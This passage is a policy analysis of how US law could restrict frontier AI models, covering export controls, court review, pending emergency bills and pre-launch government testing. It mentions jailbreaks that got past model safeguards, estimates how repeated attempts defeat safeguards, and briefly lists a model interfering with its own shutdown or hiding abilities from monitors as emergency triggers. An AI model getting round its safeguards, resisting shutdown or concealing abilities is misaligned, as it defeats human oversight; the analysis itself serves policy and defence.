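Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But it also said judges should consider what the code does, and it chose a less demanding test than the one for limits on political speech. It sent the case back to the lower court without deciding whether the export rules were valid. *The Open-Weight Paradox* therefore goes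 too far in claiming that courts have consistently applied the strictest test to limits on publishing code.

Both decisions rest on the fact that people read source code, whereas hardly anyone reads billions of weights to learn an idea. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights work mainly as instructions for machines, and Mark and Scher also think that weights are probably unprotected by the First Amendment. An essay in Lawfare argues instead that language models are pure speech because of what they model and what goes into them, so any restriction should face the strictest test.

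A model's answers may have a stronger claim to First Amendment protection than its weights. In *AI + 1A*, Barthold (2026) bases the case for protection on Americans' right to receive information whatever its source, and on the editorial choices companies make when they select training data and design safeguards. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* questions whether an answer is one person's communication to another, since ChatGPT can name Paul as the best Beatle without anyone at OpenAI agreeing. But the essay does not claim that AI systems have no First Amendment protection.

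These arguments matter less for foreigners abroad, because the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign citizens outside US territory have no rights under the Constitution. An American developer, or an American user who has lost access, would be a better plaintiff. A control that affects only users overseas is therefore easier to defend than the June order, which in practice cut off Americans too.

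Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech and argues that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections however the courts rule. The usual model for such protections is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), in which the Supreme Court required film censors to decide quickly, to go to court if they wanted to block a film, and to carry the burden of proof there.

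For open-weight models, this might give BIS thirty days to test a model, after which the developer could publish it unless BIS persuaded a judge to stop it. If BIS missed the deadline, it could not recall the weights once published. A statute could reduce this risk by automatically extending the ban for a short period while a judge heard the evidence, in private if it was classified. The developer would get a real hearing, but publication would be delayed by a few weeks.

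### Wording that covers hosted access and wording that excludes it

A drafter who wants to control hosted access should describe the activity directly instead of stretching the word "release". A clause might read:

> A provider needs a license to let a restricted user operate a listed model over a network, even if the user receives no weights, software or technology.

Which acts count as exports depends largely on who counts as a restricted user. The June order used nationality, which providers don't normally record. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* points out that opening an account typically takes only an email address and a form, that users can disguise their location with cheap software, and that an American can pass answers on to a foreigner. A rule based on location is easier to follow than one based on nationality, but it misses people who hide where they are. A list of named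 organizations and their known fronts is the easiest to follow, and it avoids treating allied customers as suspects.

The drafter also has to decide what a provider must know to be held liable. If providers are liable for every restricted user they fail to detect, cautious companies will turn away many lawful customers. The rule could instead protect a provider that carries out specified checks and promptly closes suspicious accounts. To address distillation, it could limit the volume of answers. The limit would have to apply to the combined total for linked accounts, because distillers spread their questions across thousands of accounts.

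A clause that excludes hosted access can build on the 2014 opinion:

> Letting a person operate a model over a network is not an export, reexport, transfer or release of the model if the person cannot copy or inspect its weights or source code.

This would give businesses the certainty they lacked in June. But officials could not use a license requirement on the model to stop a foreign criminal from misusing it through an ordinary account. They would have to rely on the provider's safeguards and other laws. The clause should also state whether the model's answers can be controlled technology, since otherwise the government could bring back the restriction by treating them as such.

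Congress could combine the two clauses by excluding hosted access in general, with an exception for named military and intelligence users. This would preserve the control with the clearest security purpose and leave most foreign customers unaffected. The condition about copying weights would still need careful drafting, because some large customers run models on servers they rent for their own use. If a customer's administrators can open the folder that contains the weights, they have more than hosted access, even if the contract describes it as hosted access.

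## Choosing the legal instrument and its safeguards

Once officials have decided which models and acts to control, they need a legal instrument. They can write to one company, publish a rule for every exporter, or ask Congress for a new law. The quick options involve few people and leave little public record, and Commerce used the quickest one it had in June 2026.

### Five instruments compared

| Instrument | Whom it binds | When it takes effect | Public reasons | Who must agree | How to challenge it |
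|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is-informed letter | The company that receives it | On receipt | None required | Commerce alone | License application, or a lawsuit on narrow grounds |
| Temporary control number (0Y521) | Anyone exporting a matching item | On publication, after time for drafting | Yes, with a description of the item | Commerce, Defense and State | Request to change the rule, or a narrow lawsuit |
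| Interim final rule | Every exporter it covers | On publication or soon after | Yes | Commerce, normally after other agencies review the draft | Comments afterwards, or a narrow lawsuit |
| Proposed rule with comment | Every exporter it covers | Usually many months later | Yes, normally with replies to comments | Commerce, normally after other agencies review the draft | Comments beforehand, or a narrow lawsuit |
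| New statute | Anyone Congress chooses | Often after years | Yes, in public debate | Both houses and the president | Constitutional lawsuit, plus any review the statute provides |

An is-informed letter is attractive mainly because it is fast. Chamberlain Hrdlicka's *The Off Switch* (2026), a law firm's commentary, calls the June order the fastest regulatory action against a technology company in its author's recent memory. It predicts that officials will find such a tool "very tempting" to use again. The commentary also wrongly states that there was no written order. Commerce's letter reached Anthropic the same evening.

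BIS's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (2012) created a series of temporary control numbers, 0Y521, for items that deserve control but don't fit an existing entry. The Y is a placeholder for the product group, so software goes in 0D521 and technology in 0E521. Commerce can add an item only if Defense and State agree. While an item is listed, the government has to seek a control that other countries will share, find a longer-term control of its own, or conclude that the item needs none.

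The list is in the Export Administration Regulations' *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774*. An item qualifies if it gives the United States at least a significant military or intelligence advantage, or if there are foreign policy reasons to control it. An entry can give a model number or a broader description that covers several companies' products. Each entry has a date on which the item will drop to EAR99 unless BIS renews the entry or moves it.

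A 0Y521 classification can last at most three years, according to the law firm Arent Fox's *BIS Publishes Final Regulation Creating 0Y521 ECCNs*. By comparison, eight years passed between the Wassenaar Arrangement's agreement on hacking software and the American rule adopting it. Arent Fox adds that exporters can't use BIS's normal appeals process against the classification. They can ask BIS to change the regulation, but the firm wondered whether BIS had ever granted such a request.

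Mayer Brown suggests using the 0Y521 series for AI models. Once officials know which technical features worry them, they could publish an entry that lets every developer see the threshold. The entry would still apply only to exports, so it would not settle the dispute over hosted access. But it would cover a competitor's equally capable model, which the June letter did not. Oddly, Commerce needs two other departments to agree before it can publish a control that expires, but it can send a confidential letter with no expiry date without their agreement.

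BIS can take comments on a rule before or after it takes effect. Taking them afterwards saves months but puts drafting mistakes into force. The AI Diffusion Rule, an interim final rule, gave two different figures for how much extra training an open-weight model could receive. An outside reader could have pointed this out if BIS had taken comments first.

Only a statute can give officials new powers over American users or make Commerce follow a procedure it doesn't want. But a statute is also the least reliable instrument when controls are needed quickly. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on September 17 that none of the eleven had reached the House floor.

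### ECRA's process for emerging technologies

Congress anticipated that new technologies would outpace the control list. Under Section 4817 of the U.S. Code, *Requirements to identify and control the export of emerging and foundational technologies*, the president must run a "regular, ongoing interagency process" to identify technologies essential to national security. Commerce, Defense, Energy and State take part, along with other agencies as needed.

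The process has two stages. Officials first identify a technology, drawing on public comments and sources including BIS's Emerging Technology and Research Advisory Committee. Commerce then sets controls on it. The power to impose an interim control by letter, which Commerce cited in June, applies in this second stage.

Before an emergency, officials could therefore identify "models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software" as an emerging technology, take comments on that description, and publish it. If a dangerous model of that kind appeared, Commerce could send a letter the same day and cite the earlier finding. Companies would know in advance which ability was at issue. The identification process has been slow in the past, so this plan depends on agencies starting well before they need the result.

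### What a court can review

The Administrative Procedure Act normally requires agencies to take comments on new rules and lets courts overturn arbitrary decisions. The U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* (2024), section 4821 of Title 50, exempts most functions under ECRA from both, with exceptions mainly for penalties.

This would have been a serious obstacle for Legion LegalTech, the customer that sued over the June order, because part of its case rested on that act. Its argument that Commerce had exceeded its powers was more promising. The exemption covers functions that officials exercise under ECRA, and a court could find that it does not cover an order the statute did not authorize. Constitutional claims also remain possible.

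The exemption makes it hardest to challenge the evidence behind an order. When judges ask if an agency acted arbitrarily, they usually examine questions such as whether Amazon's jailbreak was serious and whether weaker models could do the same thing. Without that review, checks on the evidence have to come from inside the government or from Congress.

Section 4821 also requires advance notice to congressional committees when the administration plans to amend the EAR. A letter to one company does not amend the EAR, so Commerce could send one without notifying the committees.

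### Kessler's testimony

Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, defended the June letter at a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing in July. He said the letter had not gone through interagency review and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026). State, Defense and Energy review license applications, but BIS does not need their formal approval to send an is-informed letter.

His answer seems right for the military-intelligence rule, which lets BIS notify a company on its own. It is harder to reconcile with section 4817, the letter's other legal basis, which depends on an interagency process. Unless several agencies had already identified a class that included these models, Commerce was relying on that process while saying it didn't need it.

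Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, asked about the reported call from Amazon's chief executive. Kessler would not confirm the call and said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When members pressed him on whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that CAISI, another part of the Commerce Department, handles such assessments.

Jayapal said the episode raised concerns about ad hoc enforcement. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the government was increasingly making major policy through private letters instead of public rules that apply equally to everyone. Ami Bera, another Democrat, praised Anthropic's cooperation but doubted that the government could make the next laboratory come forward voluntarily. Kessler was frank about how an export control can pressure companies to join a voluntary program. He replied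 that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the president's June executive order.

The two Republicans in S&P Global's account were more concerned with BIS's priorities. Keith Self asked whether Congress should examine the agency's policies before paying for more enforcement. Bill Huizenga asked why BIS had not acted on an October 2025 letter in which four committee chairmen identified high-risk sectors, including chipmaking equipment and undersea cables. Kessler told Self he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

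An interagency review might have improved the June decision. The State Department could have raised the effect on allied governments and companies, and the Energy Department could have offered technical advice. The review would not have been neutral, because the Defense Department was in a legal fight with Anthropic at the time. Other parts of the government were involved informally, since Amazon had taken its concerns to the Treasury secretary. A formal review would at least have recorded who supported the order and why.

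### Safeguards against a hasty or unfair order

Few of the order's critics reject emergency powers altogether. Anthropic itself wrote on June 12 that officials should be able to block unsafe launches through a statutory process "grounded in technical facts". *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the liberal think tank Center for American Progress, accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It recommends that Congress create a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override.

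Published criteria and written reasons would have made the biggest difference in June. With published criteria, a developer knows which ability to test for before launch. If officials must give written reasons, they have to explain what the flaw lets an attacker do that other models don't, which Commerce never did in public.

A control with an expiry date ends unless officials still think it necessary and renew it, so the company does not have to persuade them to end it. A thirty-day limit would not have shortened the eighteen-day suspension of Fable 5, but it would have given customers a date to plan around. An appeal is most useful if someone other than the official who signed the order decides it within days instead of months, because a company may lose its customers before a slow appeal succeeds.

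Equal treatment requires officials to run the same test on comparable models and treat those with similar results alike. The Center for American Progress describes two hypothetical abuses. A president could secretly give his own party early access to a new model before an election and deny it to the other party. He could also hold back one company's model while approving one from a rival in which his family had invested. A public test result would make either decision much harder to defend.

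Notice to Congress is the easiest safeguard to provide. Congress had no notice of the June order, so four House members had to write to Commerce six days later to ask basic questions about it. A congressional override is harder. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress cannot cancel an executive action by its own vote alone, so an override would need the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses.

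### When secrecy and speed are worth it

Officials can have good reasons to act before explaining. If they announce that a particular prompt gets past a model's safeguards, attackers can use it until the developer has a fix. The evidence may also come from an intelligence source they can't reveal. And advance notice of a control on weights, such as a sixty-day comment period, would give foreign buyers time to obtain copies before it took effect, which could defeat its purpose.

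These reasons support acting before a full investigation and keeping the technical details secret for a while, but they give much less support to keeping the order itself secret. Anthropic announced the June order the day it arrived, and Bloomberg published the text four days later, with no reported harm from either disclosure. Officials could have published a short statement naming the type of ability that worried them and kept the jailbreak secret until Anthropic had fixed it.

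The risk that people will rush to get copies before an order takes effect is also specific to weights. Users of a hosted model can't stockpile it, although someone distilling it could collect as many answers as possible before the deadline. Keeping an order secret until it is issued is therefore easier to justify when the order stops a company from sending weights abroad than when it cuts off ordinary accounts.

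Too many safeguards could make a useful order impossible. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that a draft bill Anthropic was circulating to lawmakers could make it legally harder to block a dangerous model than it is now. A sensible compromise is to let officials act first on limited evidence, then require more from them the longer the order lasts.

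### How the pending bills would handle an emergency

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) follows that pattern most closely. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Also in July, Democrat Ted Lieu introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which would give the Department of Homeland Security emergency powers.

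| | June letter | FRONTIER Act, July text | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Officials' view of the risk | Imminent risk of a catastrophe | Listed incidents outside testing |
| Written reasons | A named danger without evidence | Preliminary basis at first, full findings for a final order | Report to Congress |
| Expiry | None | 45 days, then renewable orders of up to 90 days | None |
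| Appeal | No process stated | Hearing, then a court after a final order | Petition within 48 hours, then a court |
| Equal treatment | No rule | No specific rule | No specific rule |
| Notice to Congress | None required | Within 3 days | Report with no deadline |

Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could suspend a model that presents an imminent risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm would have to come through certain routes, such as help with a cyberweapon that is not publicly available. The bill applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It would cover both American and foreign users, so nobody would have to decide whether answering a prompt is an export.

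The secretary would begin with a provisional order, normally after giving the company a chance to fix the problem. If the danger were too urgent for that, the secretary would have to explain why in writing. If the company asked for a hearing on day 10, the last day allowed, Commerce would have until day 40 to decide, and the order would lapse on day 45 unless the secretary issued a final one. The government would bear the burden of proof. Keeping the model suspended for a year would require a final order and at least three renewals, each with a new finding based on current facts.

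These protections take effect late, however. The bill requires Commerce to publish final orders but not provisional ones, and it bars courts from reviewing a provisional order until a final one exists, except on constitutional claims. The entire eighteen-day June suspension could therefore have taken place under a provisional order, with no publication and almost no chance of court review. Congress would have received a copy, and Anthropic would normally have had a chance to respond first. Requiring Commerce to publish a redacted provisional order within a few days would remove much of the problem with little downside.

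The bill would also make its emergency orders the only way for the government to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. This is meant to prevent another June letter, but officials who cited a smaller danger, or a different one such as foreign military use, could argue that they were still free to use an export control with none of these safeguards.

The AI Kill Switch Act defines an emergency more narrowly but sets looser rules for the response. It covers incidents such as a model interfering with its own shutdown, concealing its abilities from monitors, or causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage through behavior its developer or operator did not intend. A jailbreak that researchers find in testing would probably not qualify, so Homeland Security could not have used this power in June.

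After an incident, the department could order a proportionate response, from suspending particular accounts to shutting the model down. The company could petition within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the department did not reply within five days, the petition would fail automatically. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. The bill would also require the company to tell users, as far as practicable, how the order might affect them, which is a useful provision that the FRONTIER Act's emergency section lacks.

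Two stronger proposals appeared in early December. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to the Targeted News Service copy of his press release. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the act would require government approval before a company could launch an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two House Democrats and one Republican, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Most of its measures would not take effect for eighteen months, so they could not help with an emergency soon after passage.

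Trahan has also revised the FRONTIER Act. Hashim and colleagues describe the revision as the least prescriptive of these three, with no binding federal safety standards. All three would create a regulator in Commerce with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The July text of the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would have displaced state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that would also have overridden state AI laws.

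None of these proposals is law. Like the Remote Access Security Act, they will need reintroduction if the current Congress ends without passing them.

### A serious flaw three days after launch

Suppose an American company launches a hosted model, and three days later a researcher finds a reliable way past its safeguards. The model will now write working attacks on software that millions of people use. The weights are secure, but the company doubts the finding and won't take the model down. Assume also that courts accept that hosted access is an export, since the export instruments would otherwise not apply.

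| Instrument | Within a day | Within a month | Within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is-informed letter | Cuts off foreign users, and perhaps everyone | Commerce can exempt trusted users or withdraw it | Can remain without a new decision |
| 0Y521 number | Nothing | Could cover every model with the same ability | Needs renewal or a permanent entry |
| Interim final rule | Nothing | Possible if staff already have a draft | In force, with time for corrections |
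| Proposed rule | Nothing | Public comments may have begun | Possibly a final rule |
| New statute | Nothing | Hearings or a draft bill | Possibly law, with regulations still to write |
| FRONTIER Act order, if already law | Suspends the model for any group of users | A prompt appeal is at or near a decision | Needs a final order and repeated renewals |

Only the letter and the emergency order can take effect on the first day. If the company managed to block only foreigners, the letter would leave American criminals free to use the flaw. The emergency order could suspend the model's cyber functions for everyone and leave its other functions available. It could require a specific safeguard, and a test showing that the safeguard works, before the suspension ends.

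Until Congress passes such a law, BIS could limit its own letters by amending its regulations so that a letter controlling an AI model expires after thirty days unless BIS publishes a 0Y521 entry describing the dangerous ability. Defense and State would have to agree to the entry, which would also apply to competitors' models. A later administration could repeal the limit, but only by changing a public regulation.

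The thirty days would also give the company time to repair its safeguards, as Anthropic did in June. None of these instruments would help much if the company had published the weights at launch.

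## Testing models before launch and setting conditions for access

Government testers had attacked Fable 5's safeguards before its launch, but officials had no agreed procedure for using the results to decide whether to launch the model, limit who could use it or wait. Such testing was not new. CAISI, then called the US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute, signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, according to Insurance Journal (2026).

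### The steps in Executive Order 14409

President Trump's order of June 2, 2026, supplies part of such a procedure. The White House text describes four steps:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) build a classified benchmark of cyber abilities and set a threshold.
2. The NSA director decides whether a model crosses the threshold and is therefore a covered frontier model, after consulting CISA and the White House's cyber and science officials. A developer can ask for this decision while the model is still in development.
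3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner gets it.
4. The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defenses early.

Under the order, the 30 days end when the model launches to trusted partners, although several news reports, including one by S&P Global (2026), describe them as a period before public release. The public launch comes later, and the order sets no date for it, so the public could wait 30 days plus however long only the partners have access.

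A developer can refuse to hand over its model, but this doesn't let it avoid the designation. Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, quoted by Breaking Defense (2026), objected that the NSA decides on the designation using a benchmark "you can't see or contest". The law firm Ropes & Gray considers it significant that an intelligence agency has this job instead of a civilian standards body. It expects foreign developers to face trouble in their own countries if they submit models to US intelligence.

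The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance. This stops officials from using the order as the legal basis for a licensing system, but another section preserves the powers that agencies have under other laws. Commerce relied on one of those laws, ECRA, when it wrote to Anthropic ten days later. The Center for American Progress calls the order and the letter a stark contradiction, which is fair as a criticism of the policy but would be weak as a legal argument.

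### The limited preview of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had its next model ready before the framework existed. On June 25, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology had asked the company to release the model first to a small set of government-approved partners. According to Axios, this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

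OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 the next day, in three versions called Sol, Terra and Luna. It gave access to about 20 organizations, which it did not name, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. On the same day, Commerce let more than 100 institutions return to Anthropic's Mythos 5. Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI and the administration considered the two models about equally capable. Anthropic's list may have been about five times as long because it already had a partner program, but officials published no criteria that would confirm this.

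Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the limited preview "bad news" and said the government had requested it. The company described the preview as a short-term step toward a wider launch. Its executives told reporters that no voluntary framework existed yet, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*.

Holmberg (2026) reported on July 8 in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* that the White House had cleared the model after technical testing and talks with OpenAI executives. OpenAI scheduled the public launch for the next day, 13 days after the preview began. The delay was modest compared with the 30 days the order allows for government access alone, but the episode gave other developers little basis for planning. De Mooy (2026) points out in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that nobody had defined when the clock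 started, what would justify an extension, or what would happen when time ran out.

### The unpublished framework

The White House said in August that it had finished the framework by its deadline. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials went through the final version with invited companies on August 4.

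The best public account of the framework is Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which relies on people briefed on those meetings. The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but it doesn't clearly define either condition. During the review, the government would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit which employees could use it, and log their access. Officials from several offices would take part. The officials encouraged companies to submit versions close to the planned release. Testing a nearly finished model makes the results more relevant, but it leaves less time to fix problems.

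The framework excludes open-weight models, for which testing before launch matters most because nobody can recall them after release. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials were considering extending the framework to cover them. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Joseph Hoefer of Monument Advocacy said the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models such as Kimi K3. He is right about Chinese developers, who have no reason to volunteer, but the exclusion also leaves out American companies that publish weights, some of which might have agreed to testing.

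Semafor noted that companies without an invitation would have to decide whether to opt in to a framework they had not seen. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that more than two dozen organizations from the left and right asked the president in September to publish the framework. The nonprofit Protect Democracy had already sued for the text under the Freedom of Information Act. Its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) argued that officials were applying the framework in secret and under unknown legal authority.

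The government replied on October 30 that it would withhold all 30 records it had found. The accompanying index, described in Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), lists a seven-page document dated July 31 and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models." The government withheld it partly under the exemption for national security secrets. That is odd, because Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, that only the benchmarks and thresholds were classified. The framework remained unpublished as of early November.

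The index also lists 28 records, dated June 25 to September 17, that identify trusted partners cleared for early access. Most are emails to AI companies. So officials were still approving partners ten weeks after GPT-5.6's public launch, presumably for other models. The index does not name those models, so it does not show whether the government reviewed GPT-6 or Gemini 4. The index ends about two months before Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2.

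The NSA wants the program to be broad. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) quotes its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, as saying in late August that "we want access to all the models". He did not identify any company that had handed over a model before launch.

Test results may be even harder to obtain than the framework. In June, the Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) cited reports that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. CAISI later published results for Kimi K3, so any such instruction did not cover every Chinese model.

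### Whether the review is voluntary

When Trump signed the order, former White House AI adviser Dean Ball argued that it would work as an involuntary licensing system. On the day of the GPT-5.6 preview, he wrote in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that events had proved him right. He added that nobody, including the administration, knew the requirements for approval, and that the administration could not say what would make it comfortable with a broad launch of a model as capable as Mythos.

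Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress argues that the government's steps together amount to a licensing system, though no single step created one. He cites officials forcing two models off the market, asking OpenAI to hold back a third, and then approving its launch. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, thinks the request to OpenAI showed that the government was not singling out Anthropic. HSF Kramer (2026) describes the framework as "backed by the threat of immediate imposition of export controls".

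The administration points to the wording of its order. In a statement quoted by PBS, the government said officials were "NOT conducting oversight of all new models", because this would chill speech and innovation. OpenAI described its preview as part of its ongoing cooperation with the government, and Fortune (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic's situation.

The critics' best evidence that the program is not voluntary is a warning in July from Kessler, the head of BIS, that his agency had "tools at our disposal" for companies that ignored the order. Kessler is the official who would apply any penalty. So far, there is no public example of a company being penalized for refusing to submit a model for testing. Commerce did act against Anthropic, but that was after the company refused to withdraw models it had already launched.

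For the largest American developers of closed models, then, the review is formally voluntary but hard to refuse. It also lacks some advantages of export licensing, in which an applicant knows what to file, receives a decision and can appeal a refusal. OpenAI received a request from the White House and had no formal decision to challenge. Just Security argues that courts would quickly block a mandatory system without a basis in statute, which gives officials a reason to keep making requests.

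Congress could resolve this by making the review mandatory. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act would require an NSA review and penalize companies that avoid it, according to Faegre Drinker (2026). An essay in Lawfare proposes a voluntary testing period run by CAISI. CAISI can't stop a launch, but it and BIS are both part of the Commerce Department, so companies would accept testing more readily if Commerce promised to give developers time to fix a problem before using the results for an export control.

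### Matching the response to the evidence

De Mooy would allow a review to end in only five ways: launch, launch with conditions, limited deployment, a short delay to gather evidence, or a restriction under a named legal power. Officials would have to explain their choice in writing. If they missed the deadline, the developer could launch.

Officials would still need to know which evidence justifies which outcome. Besides what an attacker gains over uncontrolled models, they need to know how reliably the attack works, because a flaw that testers can reproduce once in a thousand attempts calls for less than one that works every time. These responses would suit a model with hosted access:

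| What testers can show | Response | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| A way past a safeguard that gives attackers nothing new | The developer fixes it and the model stays available | When the fix passes a retest |
| New dangerous help, but only in a narrow area or on rare occasions | The developer blocks that function or sends such requests to a weaker model | When the fix passes a retest |
| Reliable access to an ability above the threshold, with no quick fix | Only vetted partners can use the model | When a fix works or a comparable uncontrolled model appears |
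| The same, and attackers are using it or the developer won't limit access | Officials suspend the model under a named legal power | On a fixed date, unless officials renew the suspension with new evidence |

The public evidence suggests that the flaw Amazon found in Fable needed only a fix, since weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. Officials may have feared that the flaw exposed much more. While they checked, Anthropic could have sent every request that looked security-related to Opus, the weaker model that already received blocked requests. This would have required much broader classifiers, because Amazon's researchers had got past the existing ones. Programmers would have noticed the change, but hundreds of millions of people could have kept using Fable for other work.

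The 30 days before a launch could be divided in advance. Testers might take the first ten, the developer the next ten for repairs, and the testers five more for a retest, leaving five for the decision. The 30 days should start when testers have a working copy of the model. Otherwise a developer could use up the period by delivering a broken copy, or officials could extend it by delaying the setup.

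De Mooy's default in favor of launch works well for hosted access, because officials can still restrict the model afterwards. For weights that a developer plans to publish, a short extension under a judge's supervision would be safer.

### Why no safeguard can be unbreakable

In November 2026, the GAO, Congress's watchdog agency, published a test of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* (Dille, 2026) reports that investigators got detailed attack plans from all four despite their safeguards. A rule that suspended any model whose safeguards failed would have removed four leading American products at once.

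Failures are hard to rule out because attackers can try repeatedly. If a safeguard stops 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 459 times has a 99% chance of getting through at least once. Real attackers can do better because they learn from their failures. If the safeguard stops 99.9% of attempts instead, an attacker needs about ten times as many tries for the same chance of success, but software can make them automatically. The stricter safeguard will probably also block more harmless requests.

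The provider's response to failed attempts therefore matters as much as the safeguard. If it closes an account after 20 blocked requests, the attacker has an 18% chance of success per account and needs 23 accounts to reach the same 99% chance. Opening that many accounts is fairly easy when each requires only an email address, but much harder when each requires a verified identity.

Officials can set requirements that a company is able to meet, such as a minimum share of attacks blocked in secret tests, a maximum share of harmless requests blocked by mistake, and a deadline for fixing a reported flaw. A company that meets all of these can still suffer a jailbreak. Officials would then judge it by how quickly it found and fixed the flaw, and would reserve suspension for a flaw that exposes something serious and that the company cannot or will not contain.

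### Checking identity and nationality

Most conditions on access depend on knowing who the users are. The build times below are rough estimates for a large company that starts with little more than its users' email addresses and payment details.

| Condition | What the company needs | Rough time to build | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking by location | Internet address records and detection of disguised connections | Days | Users can route traffic through another country |
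| Identity check | Scans of documents and live pictures of faces | Weeks for new users, months for existing ones | Borrowed or forged identities |
| Nationality check | Passports or immigration records, and staff for unclear cases | Three to six months | Many citizens lack convenient proof |
| Checks on business customers | Ownership records, blacklist screening and reports on their users | Weeks for the largest, up to a year for the rest | Resellers |
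| Partner list | Separate accounts for approved organizations | Days | Outsiders depend on the list's authors |
| Limits on foreign staff | Access rules by role, and logs | Days for a list of names, months for separate systems | Loss of needed expertise |
| Security for weights | Isolated servers, controlled connections and vetted administrators | Months, or over a year for new facilities | Insiders with legitimate access |

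An ordinary identity check compares a photograph on a document with a live picture of the user. Outside companies sell this as a service, so a developer can add it fairly quickly. Establishing nationality is harder, because a standard American driver's license does not prove citizenship and many Americans have no passport. Someone with a foreign passport may also be a permanent resident of the United States.

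The number of users adds to the difficulty. If a company has to check 100 million existing users and 1% of the cases need ten minutes of manual review, the reviews would take about 167,000 hours, or a month's work for a thousand full-time employees. No company could do this in the 90 minutes that officials gave Anthropic by phone on June 12, or even in the weeks the order lasted.

A better approach is to ask for proof only when someone wants a sensitive function. Few early Fable sessions triggered a safeguard, and most users whose sessions did would have been content with the weaker model's answer. A security researcher who needs the full model could verify their identity and employer once. The company would then hold far fewer passport scans, which are attractive to thieves.

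Banks follow know-your-customer rules, which require them to identify their clients, find out who owns client companies, and watch for suspicious transactions. An AI provider can similarly check a business customer's owners against the Entity List and compare the customer's use of the model with its stated purpose. A software company that suddenly requests millions of long reasoning traces may be collecting training data for a competitor.

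These checks work less well when the customer has customers of its own. A travel company might build an assistant on a model and send every traveler's questions through one account, so the provider sees a single customer. To apply a restriction to the travelers, the provider would have to make the travel company check them and attach to each request a code that identifies the traveler without revealing a name. This would take months because thousands of business customers would need to change their software. Officials could start with customers who resell general access to the model, since distillers use them, and exempt a travel assistant that only answers questions about flights.

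### Choosing partners and handling foreign staff

A partner list is the quickest condition to set up, because a company only has to open the model to accounts it already knows. GPT-5.6 reached its first partners a day after news of the government's request. According to the government's reason for withholding the emails, the approved names come from confidential customer lists that companies submit. A business without an existing relationship with a leading developer may therefore never be considered.

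Early access to the best models can distort competition, and Ropes & Gray warn that it may give trusted partners an advantage. De Mooy calls the approved list "industrial policy without accountability" and doubts that researchers, small firms and civil society groups will ever have the standing to negotiate a place on it. Officials could reduce the problem by publishing eligibility criteria, such as responsibility for widely used software, a named security contact and a record of handling vulnerabilities properly. Officials could still keep members' names secret if attackers might target them. The rules should also state whether allied governments and companies qualify, which was still unclear in August.

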